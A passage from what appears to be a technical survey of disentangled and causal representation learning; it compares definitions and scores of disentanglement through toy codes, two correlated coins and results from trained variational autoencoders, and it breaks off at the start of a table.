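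The formula does not mention interventions. This research uses them mainly as evidence, because observations alone usually leave too many codes possible. How much an intervention helps depends on its type. A hard, or perfect, intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one changes how the variable depends on them but may leave the connection in place.

Soft interventions are not enough to distinguish the shadow's position y2 from the mixture v = y2 − 2·y1. Suppose an intervention changes the shadow's rule from y2 = 2·y1 + n2 to y2 = 3·y1 + n2. The rule for v then changes from v = n2 to v = y1 + n2. In both descriptions, one rule has changed and the pendulum's has not, so they fit equally well. A hard intervention makes y2 independent of y1, but v then depends on y1. Anyone who knows that the intervention was hard can therefore rule out v.

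Published results for linear models follow the same pattern. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Squires and co-authors that one perfect intervention on each latent variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to recover the variables. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* states that one intervention of any kind per variable allows recovery up to mixing with direct causes. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that hard interventions can suffice even if each one affects several unknown variables, while soft interventions of this kind allow recovery only up to mixing with ancestors, which include indirect causes. So a researcher who has only soft interventions may have to accept a weaker definition or add assumptions.

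However, nobody needs to name the targets in advance. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to their order, which the standard ignores anyway.

### Where do the interventions come from?

A collection of photographs shows which feature values occur together, but not what would happen if someone set one of them. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, try to overcome this limitation for three goals that they define causally. A representation is non-spurious if its features are sufficient causes of a label. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass in the background is not, even if most dogs in the data stand on grass. A representation is efficient if its features are also necessary,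 so a feature for four legs is redundant if there is already one for a dog's face. The third goal is disentanglement, for which they adopt Suter and colleagues' idea that different dimensions should capture features that do not cause each other.

Data generally can't establish that a causal link is absent, so Wang and Jordan look for a consequence of its absence that can be observed without interventions. If the features do not cause each other, then, under an additional condition, the set of values that one feature can take does not depend on the values of the others. A code can fail this test, but passing it does not prove that there are no causal links. The 2021 version of Wang and Jordan's paper also includes a result about when the data determine the representation, to which Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) constructed a potential counterexample.

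Even when someone can intervene on a feature, there may be more than one way to do it. Wang and Jordan note that one can remove the feature "dog's face" from an image by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. They resolve this ambiguity by defining an intervention on a feature as a random choice among the pixel changes that produce the desired value, so the result depends on the probabilities of those changes.

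*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) develops this into a general objection. In an invented dialogue, Omar has measured two variables with the same joint distribution as the Gaussian pair above. Sofia claims that y1 causes y2, and predicts that setting y2 to 5 will leave the distribution of y1 unchanged. Omar does something that makes y2 equal 5, but y1 is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on y1 as well. She accepts an action as an intervention on y2 alone only if y1 keeps its old distribution, so her prediction comes true whichever variable is the cause.

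Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the observational data is also valid for interventions, so no experiment can refute such a model. They also prove that any reading meeting four plausible requirements is circular. Disentanglement faces the same problem. Suppose one knob makes an object brighter and larger, and another makes it brighter and smaller. If turning a knob counts as a single intervention, each intervention changes only one dimension of the rotated code for brightness and size. If it counts as two interventions at once, the code with separate dimensions for brightness and size can still be the disentangled one.

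A defender can answer that the list of interventions must come from outside the model, as it does in most experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues describe five readings that avoid the circularity by giving up some of the requirements. They suggest that scientific practice often succeeds because protocols and background knowledge limit which actions count as a given intervention. For images from a graphics program, the program's parameters provide the list of interventions.

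For other data, defenders rely on changes that nobody designed, such as the difference between weather stations in two countries. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms, which would make them similar to interventions. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), changes across environments can identify a representation if the model restricts which parts of the mechanisms and of the map from variables to observations may change. One result it describes, for linear Gaussian models, requires sufficiently varied environments and a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. This reference condition serves much the same purpose as a hard intervention, and researchers need reasons from outside the data to believe it holds.

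## Which definitions imply which others?

The definitions conflict even without hidden causes and ambiguous interventions, which make disentanglement harder to define. Here we assume an easy case in which the factors are independent, every combination of their values occurs, and different combinations always produce different observations. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, studied when one definition implies another in similar settings. Four of the six codes in the comparison below come from their counterexamples.

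### Six codes and eight requirements

In five of the codes, y1 is an object's brightness and y2 is its size. They are independent standard Gaussians on suitable scales, and each transformation adds some amount to one of them. In the sixth code, the factors are two independent angles, such as an object's hue and the direction it faces. All angles are equally likely, and each transformation rotates one of them. A block is the group of dimensions reserved for one factor.

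- **Factors:** (y1, y2)
- **Constant:** (0, 0)
- **Copies:** two blocks, each equal to (y1, y2)
- **Stored twice:** one block (y1, y1) and one block y2
- **Rotated:** ((y1 + y2)/√2, (y1 − y2)/√2)
- **Angles:** one block (cos θ1, sin θ1) and one block (cos θ2, sin θ2)

| Requirement | Factors | Constant | Copies | Stored twice | Rotated | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dimensions | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
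| Modular by dimension | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Modular by given block | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Compact | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Explicit, with any decoder | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry definition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear symmetry definition | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Recovery up to order and scale | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

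In the table, modularity and compactness depend on which factors can change a dimension or block. In the easy case, setting one factor does not change the others, so the modularity rows also cover the causal requirement that setting a factor must not affect the part of the code for another.

A code that recovers the factors up to order and scale, the usual standard in causal representation learning, meets most of the other definitions. It is modular by dimension, compact and explicit, and in this setting it also has independent dimensions and meets the symmetry definition. Compactness alone implies independence here, because if each factor changes only one dimension, no two dimensions share a factor. Independence does not imply compactness, since the rotated code has independent dimensions but is not compact.

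### A code that contains nothing

The constant code meets five of the eight requirements despite containing no information, while the rotated code, which contains all of it, meets only three. The constant code meets more because its dimensions never change, so they are independent of everything and cannot respond to the wrong factor.

The constant code also meets the symmetry conditions if every transformation leaves the code unchanged. The code is (0, 0) before and after any change in the world, so transforming the old code gives the same result as encoding the new observation. Multiplying by the identity matrix leaves the code unchanged, so the code meets even the linear version of the conditions. Higgins and colleagues expect a disentangled code to contain information about all the factors, but none of their three conditions requires this.

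Whether the constant code is compact depends on how compactness is defined. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) defines it as at most one latent dimension predicting each factor, which the constant code satisfies. The definition in the table requires exactly one.

### Do the axes of the code matter?

The rotated code is not modular by dimension, because both dimensions respond to both factors. It satisfies the symmetry definition because each factor has its own direction in the code, along one of the diagonals, and the definition does not require these directions to be axes.

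When the transformations are shifts, every linear code that keeps all the information satisfies the symmetry definition, even if it mixes the factors. For example, in the code (y1 + 0.9·y2, y2), where y1 is brightness and y2 is size, raising brightness by 1 always adds (1, 0) and raising size by 1 always adds (0.9, 1). The independence definition excludes such linear mixtures if at most one factor is Gaussian.

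Independence and explicitness together do not imply the symmetry definition, as a nonlinear code shows. The code rotates each point (y1, y2) about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to the point's distance from the origin. This preserves areas and distances from the origin, and the joint density of two standard Gaussians depends only on that distance, so the new dimensions are still independent. The code is also explicit, because every rotation can be reversed. But if size stays at 0 while brightness goes from 0 to π/2 to π, the code goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1.57) to (−3.14, 0). These points don't lie on one line, so brightness would need the whole plane, leaving no separate part for size.

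For a mixed code, the result can also depend on the scale of each dimension. Suppose we replace both dimensions of the rotated code with their exponentials. Raising brightness by 0.98 then doubles both numbers, which takes (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (3, 1) to (6, 2). These two changes point in different directions, so the code fails. The same rescaling doesn't change the result for the code (y1, y2), because its factors are on separate axes.

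Researchers disagree about whether the rotated code should pass. Carbonneau and colleagues think it should, but Zhang and Sugiyama use a rotation as an example of an entangled code, because they assume that the blocks are known in advance. With known blocks, a later system that needs only size can read one number and ignore the rest. With the rotated code, it first needs labels or observed transformations to find the direction that represents size. So the disagreement is about whether the code must come with its division into parts or users may work out the division afterwards. The copies code raises the same issue. It is not modular by its given blocks, but it passes the symmetry definition if we regroup the two copies of y1 into one part and the two copies of y2 into another.

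Even the transformations may not determine a single division. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that one can build every shift of a plane from horizontal and vertical shifts, or from horizontal and diagonal ones. The shifts commute in both cases, so commutativity can't determine which division is right. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some groups can be divided in ways that mix position with colour. They call such divisions unnatural, but accept that the abstract group often isn't enough to identify the useful divisions.

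### The circle code

For an angle, the linear symmetry definition conflicts with both compactness and independence. The natural linear code, (cos θ, sin θ), is not compact because it uses two dimensions for one factor. These dimensions are uncorrelated, since cos θ · sin θ averages 0 over the circle, but they are dependent, since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. For example, when the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0. A penalty on total correlation would therefore discourage this code, although a penalty on correlation would not affect it.

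Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code of this kind that represents four angles in eight dimensions. Eastwood and Williams's measures, computed with random forests, gave it 1.0 for modularity, 0.7 for compactness and 1.0 for explicitness. Computed with a lasso, a linear regressor that sets weak weights to zero, the scores were 0.8 for modularity, 1.0 for compactness and 0.6 for explicitness. The lasso's compactness score of 1.0 is misleading because each angle uses two dimensions. Presumably the lasso relied on the sine alone, because θ, which runs from 0 to 2π, correlates much more strongly with the sine than with the cosine.

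Brightness and size do not cause this conflict. The code (y1, y2) fails the linear version only because a shift adds a constant to it. In the code (exp(y1), exp(y2)), increasing y1 by a multiplies the first number by exp(a) and leaves the second unchanged, which is a linear action. This code meets all eight requirements in the table. No code for an angle can meet all eight, because an explicit code that satisfies the linear version needs at least two dimensions to represent an angle.

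### One map for each factor

Zhang and Sugiyama argue that modularity and explicitness should together define disentanglement. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them, but their main result also has a short proof using ordinary functions.

Let m be the factor-to-code map. For two factors and two blocks, modularity means that m splits into one map per factor:

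m(y1, y2) = (m1(y1), m2(y2))

One can check this without finding m1 and m2. For every fixed value of y1, the first block must not change as y2 varies. Likewise, for every fixed value of y2, the second block must not change as y1 varies.

Explicitness means that some decoder h undoes the map, so that h(m(y1, y2)) = (y1, y2). Such a decoder may use the whole code to recover each factor. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if the code is also modular, there is a decoder that splits in the same way as the encoder:

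h(z1, z2) = (h1(z1), h2(z2))

To construct h1, choose any value b of y2 and define h1(z1) as the first entry of h(z1, m2(b)). Then for every y1,

h1(m1(y1)) = first entry of h(m1(y1), m2(b)) = first entry of h(m(y1, b)) = y1

The middle step uses modularity and the last uses explicitness. The construction of h2 is the same with the factors exchanged. For example, if a code has one block for column and another for colour, one can read the colour by combining the colour block with the code for column 0, decoding both factors and ignoring the column. The proof requires that every value of y1 can occur together with b, as it can in the easy case.

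Neither modularity nor explicitness alone guarantees a decoder that recovers each factor from its own part of the code. The constant code is modular, but no decoder can recover the factors from it. The rotated code is explicit, but recovering either factor requires both dimensions.

A decoder that splits does not imply a modular encoder. In the copies code, h1 can recover y1 from the first block and h2 can recover y2 from the second, but each block also contains the other factor. Zhang and Sugiyama considered adding a requirement that no block determine another block's factor, but found it hard to verify because one would have to show that no suitable decoder exists. The requirement would also be too weak, because it would allow a block that records the colour and whether the column number is even. Such a block depends on the column without determining it.

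The code that stores y1 twice is both modular and explicit, but a block such as (3, 5) corresponds to no value of y1. This matters for latent traversals. For these, Zhang and Sugiyama suggest also requiring every possible code to correspond to some combination of factors. The circle code would fail this requirement too.

They distinguish two ways a code can fail to be compact. A factor may be recoverable from another factor's block, as in the copies code, or a block may have several dimensions, as in the circle code. They want to avoid the first but consider the second largely harmless, and even useful for a cyclic factor.

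Modularity can also be extended to encoders with random outputs, such as variational autoencoders, provided that the parts of the code are independent once the factors are known. This differs from zero total correlation, which requires the parts to be independent without conditioning on the factors. The circle code, which represents an angle by its cosine and sine, meets the first condition even if each dimension counts as a part, because knowing the angle fixes both values.

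### What the symmetry definition lacks

Zhang and Sugiyama claim that modularity and the symmetry definition have essentially the same structure. In both, the factors and the code are products of separate parts, and the map between them preserves this division. For ordinary functions, one can show the connection directly if the blocks of the code are given.

Suppose a code with one block for column and one for colour meets the symmetry conditions. Then steps in colour leave the column block unchanged. Since these steps lead from any hue to any other, the column block cannot depend on colour. By the same argument, the colour block cannot depend on the column, so the code is modular.

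This argument works only if the transformations can reach every value of a factor. Suppose the objects are cubes and balls, and no transformation turns one into the other. The column block could then run from 0 to 7 for cubes and from 100 to 107 for balls. The code would still meet the symmetry conditions, even though its column block also depends on shape.

In the other direction, a code that is both modular and explicit meets the symmetry conditions. To apply a step t in colour to the code, one decodes the hue from its block, takes the step and encodes the result:

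t·z2 = m2(t·h2(z2))

This works within the colour block because the decoder splits. Modularity alone would not be enough, because in the earlier example of a screen that hides columns 3 and 4, the column block still depends only on the column, but no action fits the code. The constant code avoids this problem only because it gives all columns the same code.

The symmetry conditions can hold even when the code contains no information, so Zhang and Sugiyama propose adding one of two requirements. The weaker is that different transformations have different effects on the code space, which excludes the constant code. The stronger is explicitness, which they prove implies the weaker requirement if different transformations have different effects on the factors.

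A code can meet the weaker requirement without being explicit. One example is a three-dimensional vector that turns with an object. This code meets the weaker requirement because any two different rotations affect at least some vectors differently, but it is not explicit because the vector doesn't fully record the object's orientation.

### From definitions to scores

A logical definition only separates codes that satisfy it from codes that don't. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, developed a procedure for turning such definitions into scores. It replaces each logical term with a numerical one:

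| In the definition | In the score |
|---|---|
| a equals b | a distance between a and b |
| both A and B | the sum of their scores |
| for every value | the maximum, sum or average over all values |
| there is a map such that | the lowest score that any map can achieve |

The resulting measure of modularity is the distance between the factor-to-code map and the nearest map that splits into a separate map for each factor. The example has two binary factors and a two-dimensional code.

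| Factors | Code | Nearest modular code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0) | (5, 6) | (6, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (7, 8) | (6, 6) |

When y1 is 0, the first dimension is 1 or 3, depending on y2. In a modular code it would have a single value, and the best choice is 2. If we measure error by the average squared distance, the first dimension has an error of 1 and the second an error of 4. The score is therefore 5, compared with 0 for a modular code.

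Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a score of 0 guarantees that the definition holds. A code that meets the definition also scores 0, unless the definition contains an "if … then" statement. One definition of explicitness requires that if two codes are equal, then their factors are equal. The resulting score penalises a code that shrinks every factor to a hundredth of its size, although shrinking them loses no information.

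Zhang and Sugiyama tested their scores on ten codes for three factors, after rescaling the scores so that 1 was perfect. The constant code got 1 on all five modularity scores, as the definition requires, but 0 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, which therefore also reflects whether the code contains information. The reordered code (y2, y3, y1) got 1 on Eastwood and Williams's score but 0.74 on the new score based on variance, because Zhang and Sugiyama fix in advance which block belongs to which factor. Under most other definitions, this code is perfectly disentangled.

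The guarantee covers only perfect scores. A nonlinear code that mixed all three factors received 0.96 on the variance-based modularity score, but only 0.28 on Eastwood and Williams's score. The variance-based score depends on the scale of the code, so dividing every dimension of a mixed code by 100 divides its error by 10,000, even though the factors are just as mixed. Zhang and Sugiyama note that their scores can rank imperfect codes differently, and they leave open how reliable the scores are when only some combinations of factors occur.

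## What can disentanglement mean when the factors are correlated?

The comparison of definitions so far assumed independent factors, which are common in computer-generated test images but rare elsewhere. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can still imagine one changing without the other. When factors are correlated, a code that gives each factor its own dimension has dependent dimensions, so a code that keeps all the information and has independent dimensions must mix the factors.

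### Separate factors, dependent dimensions

Suppose that each latent dimension is an invertible function of its own factor, zj = ψj(yj). If the factors are discrete, zj takes its values with the same probabilities as yj, so H(zj) = H(yj). One can also recover all the factors from the whole code and vice versa, so H(z) = H(y). It follows that

TC(z) = H(z1) + … + H(zd) − H(z) = H(y1) + … + H(yd) − H(y) = TC(y)

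The code therefore has exactly the factors' total correlation. This also holds for continuous factors if each ψj and its inverse are smooth. The density of the code is then the density of the factors divided by |ψ1′(y1)| × … × |ψd′(yd)|, and the density of each zj is that of yj divided by |ψj′(yj)|. These derivatives cancel in the ratio whose average logarithm is the total correlation:

p(z) / [p(z1) … p(zd)] = p(y) / [p(y1) … p(yd)]

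The discrete argument also works for blocks of several dimensions, and the total correlation between the blocks then equals the total correlation between the factors. So when the factors are dependent, a penalty on total correlation can reach 0 only if the code loses information about the factors or mixes them.

### Two codes for two coins

Suppose two fair coins show the same face 90% of the time. Both show heads 45% of the time, both show tails 45% of the time, and each of the two mixed results occurs 5% of the time. Each coin has 1 bit of entropy. Once we know one coin, the only uncertainty left is whether the other matches it, which adds 0.469 bits and makes the joint entropy 1.469 bits. The total correlation is therefore 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits.

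The plain code, (y1, y2), copies the coins, so its dimensions have 0.531 bits of mutual information. The XOR code is (y1, y1 XOR y2), where XOR is 1 if the coins disagree and 0 if they agree. This is the earlier code made of the first coin and the lamp, with the lamp's on and off states swapped, and it is still lossless. Its dimensions are exactly independent, because the coins disagree 10% of the time whether y1 is heads or tails. The same is true for y2, so the XOR dimension has zero mutual information with each coin alone.

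With independent coins, both codes have a total correlation of 0. With correlated coins, the independence definition accepts only the XOR code.

| Test | Plain code | XOR code |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation (0 is best) | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score | 0.72 | undefined |
| Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score | 1 | 0.29 |
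| Explicit, with any decoder | yes | yes |
| Explicit, with a linear decoder | yes | no |
| Modular by which factors can change a dimension | yes | no |
| Symmetry definition, with one part per dimension | yes | no |
| Recovery up to order and scale | yes | no |

The mutual information gap scores the XOR code above the plain code, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants separate factors. In the plain code, y1 and y2 each carry 0.531 bits about the other, which reduces the gap for both from 1 to 0.47. In the XOR code, the XOR dimension carries no information about either coin alone, so the gap is 1 for y1 and 0.53 for y2.

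Ridgeway and Mozer's score penalises the plain code for the same 0.531 bits, and for the XOR dimension it would require dividing 0 by 0. Their written definition of modularity rejects both codes, since y1 is a dimension of both and carries information about both coins. Eastwood and Williams's score favours the plain code because a decision tree needs only one dimension to predict each coin. (The 0.29 assumes that the tree measures importance by reduction in entropy.)

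Under the causal definition, the answer depends on why the coins agree. If a hidden common cause makes them agree, turning over one coin doesn't affect the other. This changes only one dimension of the plain code, whereas turning over either coin changes the XOR dimension, so Suter and colleagues' definition accepts the plain code and rejects the XOR code. But if the second coin copies the first with a 10% error rate, the problem is the same as with the pendulum and its shadow. Turning over the first coin and letting the second follow changes both dimensions of the plain code. In the XOR code it changes only y1, because the other dimension now records whether the copying went wrong.

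### What networks learned from correlated images

Träuble and colleagues ran the first large study of how this conflict affects trained networks. They used three sets of artificial images and made one pair of factors dependent at a time, for example an object's size and its azimuth in Shapes3D. They drew the pair's values from

p(y1, y2) ∝ exp(−(y1 − α·y2)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. With σ = 0.2, values typically lie within about a fifth of the factor's range from the diagonal. All the other factors varied independently.

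They trained 4,260 networks. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised variational autoencoders, trained with the same six methods as in Locatello and colleagues' study, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE. When size and azimuth were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, two latent dimensions typically encoded both factors. Size and azimuth changed together along one dimension, following the correlation, and in opposite directions along the other, over a much smaller range. This is essentially the same as the rotated code for brightness and size, which turns two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8 into independent dimensions.

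To measure the mixing, the study linked each factor to the latent dimensions that help predict it, then removed the links from weakest to strongest. The entanglement score of two factors is the link strength at which they lose their last connection through shared dimensions.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and azimuth (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
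| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two joints of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Träuble and colleagues describe the correlated pairs' scores as substantially raised in all three datasets. The effect is large in Shapes3D but modest in the other two, where the median score for uncorrelated pairs was already between 0.13 and 0.16. They also found that averaging scores over all factors can hide the problem, since only one pair is affected.

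The networks could handle unfamiliar images even though they mixed the factors. One network reconstructed large objects at small azimuths, a combination that almost never occurred in its training data. The codes of such images extended the grid formed by the training images' codes, though the grid was at an angle to the axes.

### Why the usual training objective favours mixing

Träuble and colleagues also proved that if the true factors are dependent, a generative model with a fixed prior whose dimensions are independent can match the data distribution only if its code mixes the factors. The reasoning is similar to that for the equality of total correlations above. If each latent dimension stood for one factor, drawing the dimensions independently would also draw the factors independently, and the model would generate rare combinations too often.

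For the coins, a model that draws the two dimensions of the plain code independently, each with a 50% probability of being 1, generates disagreeing coins half the time, although they make up only 10% of the data. This puts the average log-likelihood of the data 0.531 bits below its maximum. No other independent prior for the plain code does better, because 0.531 bits is the factors' total correlation, which is the smallest possible divergence of their distribution from one with independent factors. The XOR code avoids this loss if the prior gives the XOR dimension a 10% probability of being 1.

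This is a stronger obstacle than Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. In the theorem, mixed codes fit the data as well as the right code, but when the factors are correlated, the right code fits worse than a mixed one. The obstacle comes from a prior that assumes independent dimensions, so it does not apply to a model whose prior allows them to be dependent.

Träuble and colleagues accept that a model should learn the correlations in its data if the only aim is to generate more data of the same kind. But the relation between foot length and height may be different in another age group. A user may also want to change one factor alone, or prevent a prediction from depending on a sensitive attribute. In their experiments, stronger correlations made predictions of one factor depend more on the other, according to a measure of unfairness.

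A few labels were enough to undo much of the mixing after training. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the two latent dimensions that encoded the correlated pair to the true values of both factors. They then replaced the two dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for size and azimuth fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Another 900 labels brought little improvement. The linear method failed in some cases, such as when one factor was a colour with no natural order, but a small neural network could help in those cases.

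Another remedy requires no labels. The network is trained on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without any indication of which one. The resulting codes were much better and frequently reached a perfect score on Eastwood and Williams's measure, even when the differences followed the correlation and were therefore often very small.

### Rare combinations are still possible

Some researchers have since tried to replace independence with a condition that correlated factors can meet. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that the support of the code factorise. The support is the set of codes that can occur, and it factorises if it contains every combination of the values that the separate dimensions can take:

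S(z) = S(z1) × S(z2) × … × S(zd)

In their example, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so animal and background are dependent. A cow on sand is still possible, though, so the support of the two factors factorises. Independence implies factorised support, but the converse is false.

To turn this into a training objective, Roth and colleagues measure how far the actual support S is from the full set of combinations S×. For each point in S×, they find the distance to the nearest point in S, and take the largest of these distances. This is the Hausdorff distance, which is 0 when the support is factorised (apart from points on the boundary).

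Suppose brightness and size each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible, however strongly they are correlated. The support of the code (y1, y2) is a square with sides parallel to the axes, so its distance is 0. Rotating the code by 45° turns the square into a diamond. The smallest rectangle that contains the diamond and has sides parallel to the axes has four empty corners, each 0.5 from the nearest possible code. The criterion therefore rules out the rotated code, regardless of how often each combination occurs. It could not rule out the rotated code if the factors were Gaussian, because their support would be the whole plane, which is unchanged by any rotation.

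The criterion does not distinguish the two codes for the coins either. In the plain code, all four combinations of values occur. In the XOR code, the coins can agree or disagree whether y1 is 0 or 1, so all four combinations occur there too. Both codes therefore have a Hausdorff distance of 0. A constant code also has a distance of 0, which is why Roth and colleagues also reward accurate reconstruction of the image. Rewarding reconstruction does not separate the two coin codes, since both are lossless.

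Wang and Jordan had independently proposed the same condition as a test for features that do not cause each other. Their proof assumes that a hidden common cause never makes any of the features' values impossible. The earlier 3D printer example meets this assumption, because each printer made some objects of every shape and colour. If one printer made only red cubes and the other only blue balls, the correct code for shape and colour would fail the test. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) adds theoretical support for the idea by showing how data from interventions can identify dependent factors.

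Training with this criterion involves two further approximations. Each training step uses only a small batch of images, and a combination with a probability of 5% is missing from 36% of batches of 20. Roth and colleagues also check only pairs of dimensions, because a realistic dataset cannot contain every combination of many factors. A code made of two independent coins and the lamp passes the pairwise test, although only four of its eight combinations occur.

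Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 networks. The table gives their median results on Shapes3D as percentages, using Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score on uncorrelated test images.

| Correlation during training | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 91 |
| One pair of factors | 72 | 81 |
| Two pairs | 56 | 68 |
| Three pairs | 37 | 48 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38 | 64 |

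The penalty helped in every setting, including the one without correlation, but the scores still fell as more factors became correlated. On the other two datasets, networks with the penalty scored only about 16 when one factor was correlated with all the others.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports smaller drops in score for a method that does not penalise dependence. The method trains the network so that parts of different images' codes can be combined into a valid new image. On Shapes3D, it scored 84 with independent factors and about 80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. Each score is an average over only three training runs. The method also differs from Roth and colleagues' in several ways, so comparing the two sets of scores does not isolate the effect of removing the independence penalty.

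### Independence once the factor is known

Another fix is to require independence only once a factor's value is known. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, showed that such a change is needed even when every factor is labeled. In their simplest case, a linear model predicts two Gaussian factors from a noisy measurement of each. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 during training. The table shows how much of the factors' variance the model explains.

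| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accurate prediction with independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accurate prediction with conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained only for accuracy uses both measurements to predict each factor, because the other factor's measurement helps compensate for noise. This mixes the factors slightly, and the predictions get worse once the correlation disappears. Requiring the parts of the representation to be independent is worse still, because accurate predictions of two correlated factors cannot be independent.

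The conditional version requires I(z1; z2 | y1) = 0 and I(z1; z2 | y2) = 0. The plain code for the coins meets both conditions because the dimension that copies y1 is fixed once y1 is known, and the same is true of y2. The XOR code fails the second condition because, once y2 is known, the XOR dimension determines y1, so the two dimensions share 0.469 bits.

Almudévar and Ortega build a full definition on conditional independence. Suppose zj is the dimension meant to represent yi, x is the observation and n stands for the nuisances. They state four properties:

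- **Factors-invariance:** once yi is known, zj says nothing more about the other factors, so I(zj; other factors | yi) = 0.
- **Nuisances-invariance:** once yi is known, zj says nothing about the nuisances, so I(zj; n | yi) = 0.
- **Representations-invariance:** once zj is known, the rest of the code says nothing more about yi, so I(yi; rest of z | zj) = 0.
- **Explicitness:** once the whole code is known, the observation says nothing more about yi, so I(yi; x | z) = 0.

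The first and third are versions of modularity and compactness adapted to dependent factors. A dimension that encodes a fruit's type may now carry information about its colour, but only what the type itself provides.

Almudévar and Ortega then reduce the four properties to two. A dimension is minimal for a factor if it contains no information about the observation beyond that factor, so I(zj; x | yi) = 0. It is sufficient if it contains everything that the observation reveals about the factor, so I(yi; x | zj) = 0. The scores are the corresponding proportions:

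minimality of zj for yi = I(zj; yi) / I(zj; x)

sufficiency of zj for yi = I(yi; zj) / I(yi; x)

They score the whole code's minimality by averaging each dimension's highest minimality over the dimensions, and its sufficiency by averaging each factor's highest sufficiency over the factors.

The plain code for the coins scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency. In the XOR code, y1 has a minimality of 1, but the XOR dimension has a minimality of 0 because it has 0.469 bits of information about the observation and none about either coin. The average minimality is 0.5. The best dimension for both coins is y1, with a sufficiency of 1 for the first coin and 0.531 for the second, so the average sufficiency is 0.77. The XOR code therefore fails this definition, although it satisfies factorised support.

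### How well do the new scores work?

To test the scores, Almudévar and Ortega built codes for four factors with five values each. One parameter controlled how dependent the factors were, and another controlled how much each dimension mixed them. Minimality and sufficiency were the only scores that equalled 1 for unmixed codes at every level of dependence and responded to dependence as the researchers expected. The mutual information gap and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score could not reach 1 when dependence was strongest. In a separate experiment that added nuisance information to the code, only minimality fell.

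They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, one for each combination of six network architectures and six training methods. The true amount of disentanglement was unknown, so they tested whether the scores predicted something useful under different correlations between the factors. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could identify a factor from a single latent dimension, even when the factors were strongly dependent. The older scores became much less predictive under strong dependence. Only minimality had a consistently strong positive relation to Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score.

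Sufficiency and accuracy were likely to agree, because sufficiency measures how much the best single dimension reveals about a factor and the classifier could use only one dimension. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the link between minimality and robustness, which connects a measure of information to a measure of what happens when factors change.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that sufficiency is equivalent to representations-invariance and explicitness together, but they prove only that minimality implies factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance. The converse is false, although they state that a code has all four properties if and only if it is minimal and sufficient. Suppose y1, y2 and a nuisance n are three independent fair coins, and the dimension for y1 takes four values that record both y1 and y2 XOR n. Once y1 is known, this dimension gives no information about y2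 alone or n alone, so it has both kinds of invariance. But it gives one bit about the pair, so its minimality is only 0.5.

Almudévar and Ortega mention such joint effects as a reason to measure minimality directly. So the counterexample does not invalidate the scores, but a definition based on the four properties is weaker than one based on minimality and sufficiency.

Conditional definitions also depend on how detailed the labels are. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers sensor data labelled with a person's activity and identity. People may perform the same activity in different ways, or modes, and some people may favour certain modes. Suppose one person usually walks fast and another slowly. The part of the code for body movement then provides a clue to identity even when we know that the person is walking. Requiring independence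 given the label "walking" would penalise a code that correctly records the movement, so the paper conditions on the mode instead.

### The score can change while the encoder stays the same

Zhang and Sugiyama object that definitions based on mutual information treat the distribution of the factors as fixed, although it may differ between training and later use. The two-coin table shows how much this matters, since its rows use the same encoders and differ only in how often the coins agree.

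| Coins agree | Gap, plain code | Gap, XOR code | Sufficiency, plain code | Sufficiency, XOR code |
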